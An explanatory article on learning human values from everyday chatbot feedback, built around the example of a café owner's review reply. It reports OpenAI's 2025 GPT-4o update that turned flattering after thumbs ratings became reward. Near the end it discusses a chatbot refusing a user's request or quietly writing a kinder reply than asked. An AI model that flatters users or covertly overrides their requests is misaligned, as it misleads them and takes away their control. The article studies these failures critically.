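# Learning human values from everyday conversations with deployed AI systems, and how it goes wrong

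## How a deployed system can learn from its users

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a language model, a very large set of numbers called weights, which a company has adjusted until the chatbot produces useful text. After release, the company can record when people praise, correct or rate the chatbot, or stop using it, and use those records to adjust the weights again.

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, are interested in this for reasons beyond improving products. Nobody has written down human values in a form that a machine could follow. Everyday conversations seem like another possible source, because people show what matters to them when they ask for help with a job application or a family quarrel. Whether a system can learn values from these conversations is still an open question.

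There is certainly plenty of material. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. If one in a thousand of them pressed a rating button once a week, OpenAI would collect 1.2 million ratings every week. (The one in a thousand is a made-up rate, to give a sense of size, and the headcount makes no deduction for people who have opted out of training.)

### One turn of the cycle

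Suppose a café owner, Marta, finds a one-star review in which a customer complains that the soup came cold and the waiter shrugged. She asks a chatbot for a public reply and gets a long, very apologetic draft. She types "shorter, and stop grovelling". The second draft is three curt sentences that imply the customer is exaggerating. Marta clicks the thumbs-up, copies the text and posts it.

Suppose her settings allow the company to train on her conversations. ChatGPT's settings do unless the user opts out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The company stores the conversation and the click. Later, its engineers turn many such records into scores and train the model to produce replies like the high-scoring ones more often. They test the changed model and release it. The next café owner with a bad review gets a slightly curter draft, and their reaction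 can be used in the next round of training.

Unlike the text in a fixed collection of books, users' reactions depend on what the model produces. Marta could approve of the curt draft only because the model had produced it.

Companies usually update a deployed model's weights in batches, not while a user is talking to it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in roughly its first year. Before a release, according to the same post, OpenAI runs an A/B test in which it gives the candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, their choices between two answers shown side by side, and their usage patterns. If the company then ships the version that people liked better, users have shaped the product even if none of their feedback was used for training.

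### The three steps of training

A chatbot learns most of what it can do from text unrelated to its users. In the first step, pre-training, engineers train the model to predict the next piece of a text, using an enormous collection of writing. OpenAI (2025) draws mainly on publicly available data and data from partnerships, leaves out known spam sites and aggregators of personal data, and removes duplicates. After pre-training, a model can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant because it may well follow a question with more questions.

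Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Engineers take example requests paired with good answers, written by people or existing models, and adjust the model's weights so that it produces similar answers.

The last step is reinforcement learning, where user feedback most naturally enters. In OpenAI's description, the model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them using its reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. A reward signal is a number that training is meant to increase. OpenAI combines several, covering whether responses are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them.

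Marta rated one reply, but training generates huge numbers of new replies that no user has seen. Engineers commonly score these with a reward model, a second model that learns from past ratings to predict how good a new response is. The chatbot then learns from predicted approval, including any errors in the prediction.

The weight given to each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. Suppose a company scores replies by $R=(1-w)Q+wA$, where $Q$ is a quality score from a careful grader, $A$ is predicted user approval, and $w$ is the weight on approval. A frank draft that admits the soup was cold gets $Q=0.8$ and $A=0.4$, while a curt draft gets $Q=0.5$ and $A=0.9$. If only the weight changes, the frank draft wins 0.72 to 0.58 at $w=0.2$, but the curt draft wins 0.70 to 0.60 at $w=0.5$. The order flips at $w=0.375$. These numbers are invented, and real systems need not use a weighted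 average.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more flattering. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

### Users and paid annotators

Companies also pay people to judge answers. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes reviewers who assess whether responses were low quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones for the models to learn from. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists crowd workers among the sources of training data. Anthropic also uses a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution, to guide training and judge outputs, rather than relying on human ratings for that part of the process.

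A paid annotator typically follows instructions, rates whatever they are given, and has no stake in how the café's quarrel ends. Marta has no instructions and rates only when she feels like it, but she knows things the annotator cannot, such as whether the soup really was cold and what tone her regulars would expect from her. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, which helps protect privacy but also means the reviewers judge the words without knowing much about the user.

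People often ask a chatbot something because they don't know the answer, so they are poor judges of whether the reply is right. OpenAI found that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but also that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. User feedback therefore seems to be decent evidence of whether a reply suited the person, but much weaker evidence of whether it was true.

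### What Marta's reactions are evidence of

Her thumbs-up is button feedback, a rating given on purpose. Such ratings are easy to count and pool. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*, which announced that the company would train on chats with its Copilot assistant, gives an aggregated set of thumbs ratings as its first example of what the models could learn from. But a single click does not show whether she liked the draft's length, its tone, or the dig at the customer. The surrounding conversation helps with that, and companies keep it. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years when a user clicks either thumb.

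When Marta writes "Shorter, and stop grovelling", she is giving naturally occurring feedback, which is praise, correction, rephrasing or a request for clarification in the user's own next message. It is much more informative than a click because it identifies the fault and points to the remedy. But Marta wrote it to get a better draft, not to rate anything, so a person or program has to interpret it. "Shorter" might be a complaint about the first draft, or a new request from someone who was happy with the long version and now wants one for a text message.

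Copying the draft is a behavioural signal, something the user does that the company treats as feedback. Such signals exist even when the user gives no rating or comment, but they are the hardest kind of feedback to interpret. A user who leaves halfway through may have found what she needed or given up. The company's own interests can also bias its interpretation. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) points out that a larger role for advertising would give chatbot makers an incentive to increase engagement. The company would then want users to spend more time chatting, whether or not they were better off.

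In Marta's case, every signal indicates that the curt reply was a success. But when she rereads it the next morning, she regrets it. The soup had been cold, she had tasted it herself, and she takes pride in treating her guests fairly. She deletes the reply on the review site, where the chatbot's maker cannot see her do it.

The company recorded a preference, meaning her choice of one option over another at a given moment, in this case late at night and while angry. Fairness to guests is one of her values, something she holds to be important and would stand by on reflection. The two can coincide. If the first draft had apologised for things that never happened, she might have complained about grovelling because she cared about honesty, and the click would have looked the same. How far behaviour can reveal the value behind it is a separate and hard problem.

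### Where the system keeps what it learns

"Learning from users" can mean quite different things depending on where the result ends up, and the damage from a wrong lesson also depends on where it ends up.

Within one conversation, the weights stay as they are. Marta's complaint changes the next draft because the program feeds the conversation so far back into the model each time it produces a reply. A misreading here costs one bad draft, and another message can put it right. When she opens a new chat without any memory feature, the lesson is gone. (What she did with the draft in the meantime is another matter, as the review site shows.)

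A stored memory lasts longer. The system might save a note such as "prefers brief replies, dislikes apologies" and add it to the model's input in later conversations. A persona is a fuller description of one user's tastes and habits, drawn from past chats. If the note about Marta is wrong or too broad, the error carries over into later conversations. A month later, she might ask for help apologising to a supplier she has paid late and get a cold draft. The error affects only her, but she may never connect the draft to the earlier conversation. OpenAI reports that memory made the effects of flattery worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad increase.

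Users can at least inspect this kind of learning. Google lets eligible users view, edit and delete a summary of what Gemini has stored about them. Microsoft gives Copilot users similar controls and lets them choose separately whether to allow memory and model training. Gemini may use sensitive information from a user's chats to personalise replies, while Microsoft designs Copilot never to personalise based on health or political views. Microsoft's rule protects privacy, but it also excludes some of the most direct evidence of what a person values.

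Mistakes do the most harm in the weights, because all of a model's users share them. If training has made the model too curt, it is too curt even for people who never asked for that, and no one can remove Marta's contribution from the weights the way she could delete a note. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* states that switching training off keeps a user's chats out of future training runs, but the data stays in models that Anthropic has already trained and in training already under way.

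A company can withdraw the whole version. OpenAI began rolling out its flattering GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was quick, but it also withdrew changes in the same update that were meant to improve memory and bring in fresher data.

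### Who trains on chats now

*Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) names ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as services that collect conversations to improve their responses. The University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026) cites a similar finding from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, covering nearly all leading developers.

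| Service | How a user can stop training | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI, March 2026) | Opt out in the settings or privacy portal, or use Temporary Chat | OpenAI excludes business and API data unless the customer opts in |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Switch off model improvement, or use an incognito chat | Chats flagged for safety review may still train safety models |
| Gemini (Google, October 2026) | Turn off "Keep activity", or use a temporary chat | Feedback that the user chooses to send still counts |
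| Copilot (Microsoft) | Opt out of model training | Microsoft excludes under-18s, users who are not signed in, work accounts and several countries |

Companies differ in how they let users choose whether their chats are used for training. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to decide. The company keeps chats for five years if users allow training and for 30 days if they don't. New users choose at sign-up, but Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* reports that the setting is on by default. Google likewise stated in March 2025 that Gemini's activity setting was on by default for adults.

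Meta adds people's interactions with its AI features to its training data on a rolling basis. In late 2024, according to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024), only users in Brazil and Europe could opt out, though users elsewhere could delete their chats with Meta AI to keep them out of future training. Fortune (2025) reported that Europeans could still opt out when Meta prepared to train on public posts and chatbot conversations there. Axios reported that by August 2026 Meta had begun to introduce an incognito mode that stores no data. Apple, by contrast, handles what it can on the user's device and says that its cloud system uses data only to fulfil the user's request.

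These policies describe what a company may do with a chat, but they are a poor guide to what it actually does. A company with permission to train on conversations might use them as examples of how people phrase requests, or it might turn every thumbs-up into reward. OpenAI described its use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in a post-mortem after the update had gone wrong.

The exceptions also affect whose reactions a model can learn from. A Gemini user who has turned "Keep activity" off contributes nothing to training unless she sends feedback, in which case Google collects the feedback and up to the last 24 hours of her chats. People who guard their privacy therefore enter the data only when something has pleased or annoyed them enough to report it. Microsoft does not train on Copilot conversations from Brazil, Nigeria, South Korea, Vietnam, Israel or mainland China.

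## Deciding what can be inferred about a user's values

The chatbot's maker knows that Marta complained about grovelling, liked a curt draft and copied it. It would have to infer her values from these actions. Researchers began studying this problem years before there were chatbots, mostly with robots in mind, and their results apply fairly directly to chatbots.

### Working backwards from behaviour

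Inverse reinforcement learning runs reinforcement learning backwards. It starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), on the assumption that the person under observation acts optimally. The algorithms look for a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action according to how much the person wants it. (Unlike a company's reward signal, it is supposed to be in the person already.)

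Suppose a driver takes the longer road home every day. Even if we assume she never makes mistakes, many explanations fit her choice. She may like the view, hate the traffic lights on the short road, or want to pass her mother's house. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because if she wants nothing then every route is equally good. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, Ng and Russell narrow the options by looking for a reward function that fits the behaviour and also has useful properties, such as a clear difference between good and bad behaviour. These added requirements are sensible, but they come from the engineer rather than the driver.

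The ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert, by the expert's own standard, without finding out what that standard is. That would be enough for a chatbot that only had to write what Marta would have written herself. But she went to the chatbot for something better, and what counts as better depends on what she wants.

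### Allowing for mistakes

People often choose something other than what they would most like. The usual way to allow for this is a noisy-choice formula, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe as the most common model of its kind in machine learning and alignment:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\big)$$

Here $c$ is an option, $U(c)$ is its utility, meaning how much the person wants what it leads to, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average where the result is uncertain. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta=0$ she picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows she comes closer to always picking the best. With only two options, A and B, the formula becomes

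$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta\,[U(A)-U(B)]\big)}$$

If A is worth 1 more to her than B, she picks A 50% of the time at $\beta=0$, 73% at $\beta=1$ and 95% at $\beta=3$. Engineers use the same formula to turn people's comparisons between two answers into scores for a reward model.

Only the product of $\beta$ and the utility gap affects the choices. Someone who mildly prefers A and chooses carefully (a gap of 0.5 with $\beta=2$) behaves just like someone who prefers A more strongly but chooses less carefully (a gap of 1 with $\beta=1$). We can still rank the options correctly, but we can't separate how strongly someone prefers A from how carefully they choose.

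The assumption about mistakes is a bigger problem. In this model, mistakes are random, so over many choices people still pick the better option more often. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people err in consistent directions. For example, people choose differently depending on how a question is framed, and they misjudge very high and very low probabilities. When a mistake is consistent enough, it can't be distinguished from a preference.

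### Two people with the same ratings

Suppose a chatbot shows its users two assessments of their business plans, one truthful and one flattering, and asks which they prefer. Nadia values truth at 2 and flattery at 1. But praise has a pull on her that she doesn't endorse, and at the moment of choosing it adds 2 to the flattering answer. Tom values truth at 2 and flattery at 3, and has no such bias. With $\beta=1$, Nadia chooses as if flattery were worth $1+2=3$, so for both of them

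$$P(\text{flattery})=\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+e^{2}}\approx 0.73$$

Even with a million ratings from each, the company would only estimate the 73% more precisely. If it first thought a given user was equally likely to be a Nadia or a Tom, it would still think so after seeing the ratings.

The list could also include stranger people, such as Vera, who values truth at 3 and flattery at 2 but has $\beta=-1$, so she tends to pick whichever she values less.

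| User | Truth | Flattery | How the user chooses | Picks flattery | Better served by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 2 | 1 | Bias of 2 towards flattery | 73% | Truth |
| Tom | 2 | 3 | No bias | 73% | Flattery |
| Vera | 3 | 2 | Tends to pick the worse option | 73% | Truth |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They split a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which stands for everything that turns wants into actions, including biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. More observation can't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

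The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation, which is Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation, and they find that it points the wrong way. Some very short explanations are absurd. The person may want nothing and simply act as she does. She may want, at each moment, exactly the action she takes. Or she may want the opposite and fail every single time. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these contain hardly anything else. A realistic one probably has to be longer, since it must also specify how strong each bias is in each situation. (Irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine.)

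Simplicity also fails to rule out the reverse of a sensible explanation. If one flips the sign of both the wants and the planner, the behaviour stays the same and the program is about as short. Vera is Tom with both signs flipped. (That makes her values −2 and −3, and adding 5 to each changes nothing about her choices.)

A wrong guess can also lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever an assistant does, there is some reward function that fits the person's behaviour and under which the loss is at least half the worst possible.

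The sign flip seems hard to avoid if length is measured in a reasonable programming language. The claim that realistic explanations are longer is weaker. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for it in detail but call it a conjecture.

Nobody who saw Vera's ratings would conclude that they came from someone like Vera. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often reach the same conclusions. They infer that people must share assumptions that didn't come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. A system that has some of these assumptions can still learn about values, but part of what it infers about Marta will then have come from its designers.

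### Ways of telling them apart

One candidate is an assumption about where mistakes come from, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour resource rationality, the idea that people make reasonable use of limited time, attention and memory. Acting from habit, for example, saves the effort of planning. On this view, a choice is better evidence of what someone wants if they have thought about it for longer. A system could discount a click that Marta made in seconds, late at night, and give more weight to her second thoughts.

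Armstrong and Mindermann had thought the idea extremely difficult to carry out, and had objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. The second objection seems to apply only to some versions, since one can assume that people economise on thinking without assuming anything about evolution. But the idea may not explain Nadia's weakness for praise, which needn't come from a shortage of time. She might think for an hour and still click on the flattering answer.

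A person's reasoning can reveal what they value when their choice alone doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and deciding whether to call or fold. She may want to win his money, or she may want to charm him by letting him win. Calling could serve either of these opposite aims, but an observer who knew what she based her decision on could tell which she had. If she calls because of her cards, she expects to win and wants the money. If she calls because Bob seems confident, she expects to lose and wants to charm him.

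A chatbot can't observe a user's motives directly, but users tell it their reasons unusually often. If a user asks for a revision, "stop grovelling, we did nothing wrong" and "stop grovelling, it sounds fake" might produce the same second draft, but they suggest rather different values.

The system can also ask the user. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a framework, now usually called the assistance game, in which asking and teaching arise naturally. The paper identifies two flaws in plain inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that adopted its owner's reward function would try to get coffee for itself in the morning. Second, an owner who makes her coffee efficiently while the robot watches teaches it poorly, because she never shows it where the spare coffee is.

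In an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same world, and both are rewarded according to the human's reward function, which only the human knows. This gives the robot an incentive to learn the function and the human an incentive to help.

In their example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51, on her own she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But two staples could lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, whereas one of each leads it to make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between about 0.45 and 0.55, rather than only at exactly 0.5, as she would if she ignored the robot.

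When a person teaches a robot by example, her choice is partly a message, and the robot has to interpret it as one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The robot learned more from simulated humans who set out to teach than from simulated experts who simply did the task well. It learned nothing if it assumed that its teacher acted randomly. Assuming a moderately rational teacher worked better than assuming a perfect one, because many different reward functions predicted the same perfect path. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later exponentially reduced the computation required and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational.

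The same reasoning can show when a question is worth asking. Suppose a user is equally likely to be like Nadia or like Tom. Truthful answers are worth 2 on average, and so are flattering ones, since $(1+3)/2=2$. If the chatbot asks first and gets a reliable answer, it can give Nadia truth and Tom flattery, for an average of 2.5. The question is worth asking if the annoyance it causes takes away less than 0.5. If the user's answer is right only 80% of the time, the average falls to 2.3 and the limit on annoyance to 0.3.

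An assistance game assumes that the human knows her own reward function, but Marta may not have known hers. If asked late that night, she would probably have said that she wanted to put the customer in their place. Her answer would also just be more behaviour, so the system would still need an assumption about how answers relate to wants. It is fairly safe to assume that people mostly mean what they say, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values.

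Marta lacked time to reflect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss aiming at informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if she knew more and had thought harder. One could ask Nadia and Tom again the next morning. If a night's sleep removes Nadia's bias and changes nothing else, she picks flattery 27% of the time, while Tom still picks it 73% of the time. Each truthful choice then multiplies the odds that the user is like Nadia by $e$, about 2.7, and each flattering choice divides them by the same amount. After seven truthful choices out of ten, the odds are $e^{4}$, or about 55 to 1.

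Appealing to what a user would want if they reflected relies on a normative assumption. It also assumes that the user has settled wants for reflection to uncover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that informed preferences are little help when a person's values really change, and the problem is harder still when the chatbot has helped to change them.

### What a month of chatting revealed

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) tested how well a language model can infer people's values from their conversations. Twenty people chatted with "Day", a chatbot that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and behaved like a curious friend. Its instructions did not mention values. Each participant sent an average of 159 messages over about 24 days, on topics from rodeos to guilt about a PhD. Participants also filled in a standard psychological survey that measures 19 broad values, such as tradition,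 achievement and care for nature. They rated 57 statements from 1, "not like me at all", to 6, "very much like me". A language model then read each person's chats and answered the same 57 items on that person's behalf.

The model matched the person's own answer exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Random guessing on a six-point scale would be exactly right one time in six and within one point at most half the time, so the model had learned something, but less than one might think from the 63.6% figure alone. At the level of whole values, the model's scores and the person's correlated moderately, at about 0.58.

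The average also hides large differences between values. Yun and colleagues report a measure of agreement called weighted kappa, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. It reached 0.48 for humility and 0.41 for achievement. For the freedom to form one's own ideas, the model came within one point 75% of the time, yet kappa was 0.01. The likely reason is that most participants gave similar answers, so a model could score well without telling one person from another. (The participants' own answers to the three items on that value were also inconsistent with each other, so the survey may be a poor yardstick there.)

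Some of the errors would matter a great deal in a system that trained on its inferences. One participant rated the security of his country at 5. The model rated it at 2 for him because the subject had never come up, but people can care about things they don't mention. After reading the model's explanation, he began to agree with it. Another participant rated being wealthy at 5, and the model gave him 2, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. A third had written that she exists as if embarrassed to exist. The model gave her 6 for wanting to avoid being shamed, but she gave herself 3 because she doesn't much mind what others think.

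Survey answers can also be wrong. One participant found that she had misread some questions that the model had understood correctly. Another had rated her care for nature at 5, while the model had given her a 2. She thought the 2 was fair in a way, because she did care but wasn't doing much about it. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 chose the one from their own survey and 5 chose the model's.

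Yun and colleagues also asked participants to rate answers that a model had written in their name to questions about wealth, community and personal matters. On a scale from 0% ("not like me at all") to 100% ("very much like me"), answers based on the chats averaged 77%, those based only on the survey scores 73%, and those based on random values 51%. The gap between chats and survey is small, and part of it could come from tone. Participants were judging whether an answer sounded like them, and a model can copy someone's way of talking while getting their values wrong.

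These figures are rough because they come from 20 participants in their twenties, recruited through the researchers' own networks, and Yun and colleagues call them descriptive. Participants also shared more personal material with Day than they would when asking for a polite email. Nobody trained a model on the results, so the study covers only the first step, reading values from what people write.

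### Values that users state outright

A much larger study, *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), gives an idea of how often values come up. The researchers took 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer called for judgement more than facts. They then had Claude models list the values in each. The main result is a catalogue of 3,307 values that Claude expressed, such as helpfulness and transparency. Because the catalogue describes the model's behaviour, it shouldn't be read as a survey of what users care about.

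The researchers did collect 2,483 user values as a by-product, under a stricter rule. To protect privacy, they counted only values that users stated explicitly. If someone choosing between a resort and a campground for a family reunion wrote that they wanted everyone to come and strengthen the family's bonds, "family bonds" would count. Concern for poorer relatives would not count, even if the user had mentioned the prices. Under this rule, 54.9% of the conversations contained no user values.

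The share of conversations found to contain user values depends heavily on the question. It was 45.1% under the explicit rule, but 64.3% for the same conversations with a separate prompt that asked how Claude had responded to the user's values. Neither number is wrong, but a company that wanted to train on "the values in the chat" would have to choose between them.

Many of the values that users stated were about the task they were doing. The most common was authenticity, in 3.8% of conversations, followed by efficiency and clarity. Authenticity came up most when people were writing marketing content, fiction or job applications, so it may often have meant that the text should sound genuine. Marta's "stop grovelling" could easily be labelled as authenticity too.

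Claude also repeated users' values back to them, expressing the same value in 20.1% of supportive exchanges where the user showed one. The method doesn't record who brought the value up first. Huang and colleagues accept that conversations alone can't fully determine the underlying values.

### Whether to aim at preferences at all

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even a perfect record of a user's preferences would be the wrong target. A preference leaves out the reason for the choice, and without the reason a system can't tell what the person would want in a new case. Marta preferred the curt draft. If she chose it because she hates insincerity, she would also want a frank letter to the supplier she has paid late. If she chose it because she was angry, the system can't infer from that choice what kind of letter she would want.

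They suggest thinking of a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several separate standards, such as honesty and kindness, then weighs these against each other as far as she can, and then acts. Sometimes the weighing fails, as in their example of choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may be unable to rank the two and still not be indifferent between them. A single utility number can't represent that, so a system that has to assign one will make up an answer.

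Preferences are still useful because they are easy to record and compare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score works well enough for narrow jobs such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. They object to using one for a general assistant that helps someone with many kinds of tasks over a long time.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, want to aim at values directly, so they need a definition clear enough to judge a chatbot's answer by. They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". When you choose a restaurant for catching up with an old friend, you need one that is open, and you may also want one that is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion is a value, because it reflects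 something you care about beyond the booking.

In one study, a chatbot asked a representative sample of 500 Americans what an assistant should consider when it answers difficult requests, including a Christian girl's question about abortion. It turned each person's reply into a short card describing a value. "Freedom" would be too vague for a card, but a card could describe helping the girl make her own choice without imposing an agenda. Participants then judged which of two cards was wiser in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph".

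Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the result was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest. These figures are high for such divisive questions, but they only measure whether people liked the process. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph for later work. The values also came from an interview designed to draw them out, which is very different from an everyday request for help with a bad review.

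Aiming at inferred values can also lead a system to override a person's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a machine maximises what it takes to be a person's true reward function, and she is not fully rational, it can score higher by taking the decision away from her. A chatbot that correctly inferred that Marta values fairness might refuse to write the curt reply, or quietly write a kinder one than she asked for. She would have reason to object to either, and more so if the inference were wrong.

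Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would avoid this by aiming instead for the standard of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits that it is unsure what the user wants and leaves hard choices to her. It gives her values some priority over her immediate request, without manipulating her, and considers other people's interests. For Marta, it might write the shorter draft without the hint that the customer was exaggerating, and ask her whether the soup really had been cold.

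They argue that companies already do something close to this. When paid annotators rate an answer for helpfulness or harmlessness, they apply a standard, regardless of which answer they would have liked to receive themselves. Marta's thumbs-up is a different kind of evidence, which can help a system learn how to assist her in particular. On this view, though, the standard of good assistance should come from a wider agreement among the people it affects, including the customer who got the cold soup.

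## Collecting feedback from ordinary conversations

To learn from Marta's message, "shorter, and stop grovelling", a company first has to recognise it as a comment on the first draft. She didn't press a feedback button, and her message is logged with millions of others, most of which only ask for something. Language models can pick out such comments, though not very accurately, and researchers disagree about how useful the comments are.

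### Where researchers get the conversations

Chatbot companies rarely publish their users' chats, so most of the public research relies on two collections of about a million conversations each. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to let the researchers publish their chats. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses, mostly in the United States, Russia and China. In a sample of the English conversations, 62% of users wanted help with writing and 7% with code.

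The other collection, usually called LMSYS, comes from a free website where visitors could try 25 models. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gathered the conversations between April and August 2023 from about 210,000 IP addresses. Visitors consented through the site's terms of use. They could talk to one model or put the same question to two and compare the answers. Almost half the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, an early open model that is very weak by today's standards.

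Neither group of users is much like the general public. Someone like Marta would probably have used ChatGPT itself. Zheng and colleagues believe that most LMSYS users were hobbyists and researchers testing the latest models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS chats as evaluation sessions. Zhao and colleagues suspect that WildChat's users lean towards people in IT and readers of the Reddit forums where the link circulated. WildChat didn't require an account, which may have attracted people who wanted to hide what they were doing. At least one of two automatic filters flagged 10.46% of its user messages as toxic.

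WildChat and LMSYS also differ in content. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring both, shows a cluster of requests for image-generator prompts in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry questions in LMSYS. Some "users" may be scripts rather than people, since Zheng and colleagues found groups of near-identical messages that look automated. A later edition of WildChat, with 4.8 million conversations, has huge unexplained spikes in daily traffic. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which uses that edition to follow people over time, treats its results on individual users with caution because an IP address only roughly identifies a person.

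### Five kinds of feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sort feedback into four kinds of complaint and one kind of praise. They wanted categories that a reader could recognise from the text without guessing the user's mood. One author then read the first 300 LMSYS conversations with more than one user message and counted the cases by hand. The messages below are invented examples of what Marta might have typed.

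| Category | What the user does | Sample message | Hand count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Asks for the same thing again in other words | "I meant a reply I can post under the review" | 37 |
| Correction | Points out a fault and gives the remedy | "No, the soup was cold, so don't deny it" | 18 |
| Complaint without correction | Points out a fault and stops there | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Request for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have contained | "Are you sure I should offer a refund?" | 24 |
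| Praise | Thanks the chatbot or confirms that the answer was good | "Perfect, thank you" | 9 |

Corrections such as "Shorter, and stop grovelling" are the most useful kind of feedback because they describe the answer the user wanted, while "That's wrong" only marks an answer as bad. When a user rephrases a request, an engineer can treat the second answer as better than the first, provided it actually was. Requests for clarification are the mildest complaints and the hardest to tell from ordinary curiosity.

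Earlier researchers also had a category for users who notice an error and continue anyway. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left it out because nothing in the user's message shows that they noticed the error.

Removing offensive and non-English chats left 223 conversations, and 77 of them (about a third) contained feedback. The sample included only conversations that went beyond one exchange, which about two thirds of LMSYS conversations don't. A second reader reviewed part of the sample and agreed fairly well with the first about which messages were feedback (a kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). When both saw feedback, they chose the same category 79% of the time.

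### Asking a model to label the messages

Nobody can read a million conversations by hand, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the job to Mixtral, an open language model. Their prompt describes the five patterns, with a few words of example for each, and then supplies the conversation. The model has to copy out the words that contain feedback and name the pattern, in a fixed format that a program can read, or else answer "No Feedback". A script throws away any result in which the copied words don't appear in one of the user's messages, which removes feedback that the model has made up. (The prompt introduces all five patterns as responses to errors by the assistant. That is odd for praise, and might encourage the model to see complaints.)

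The categories matter a great deal. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* (2024), also describes a test of a prompt that asked only for any text showing how satisfied the user was. The model returned 693 passages from the test conversations, and none matched the hand labels. It often picked the user's opening request, which can't be feedback because it comes before any answer. Asking the model to rate its confidence didn't help, because it gave over 96% of its findings the top score.

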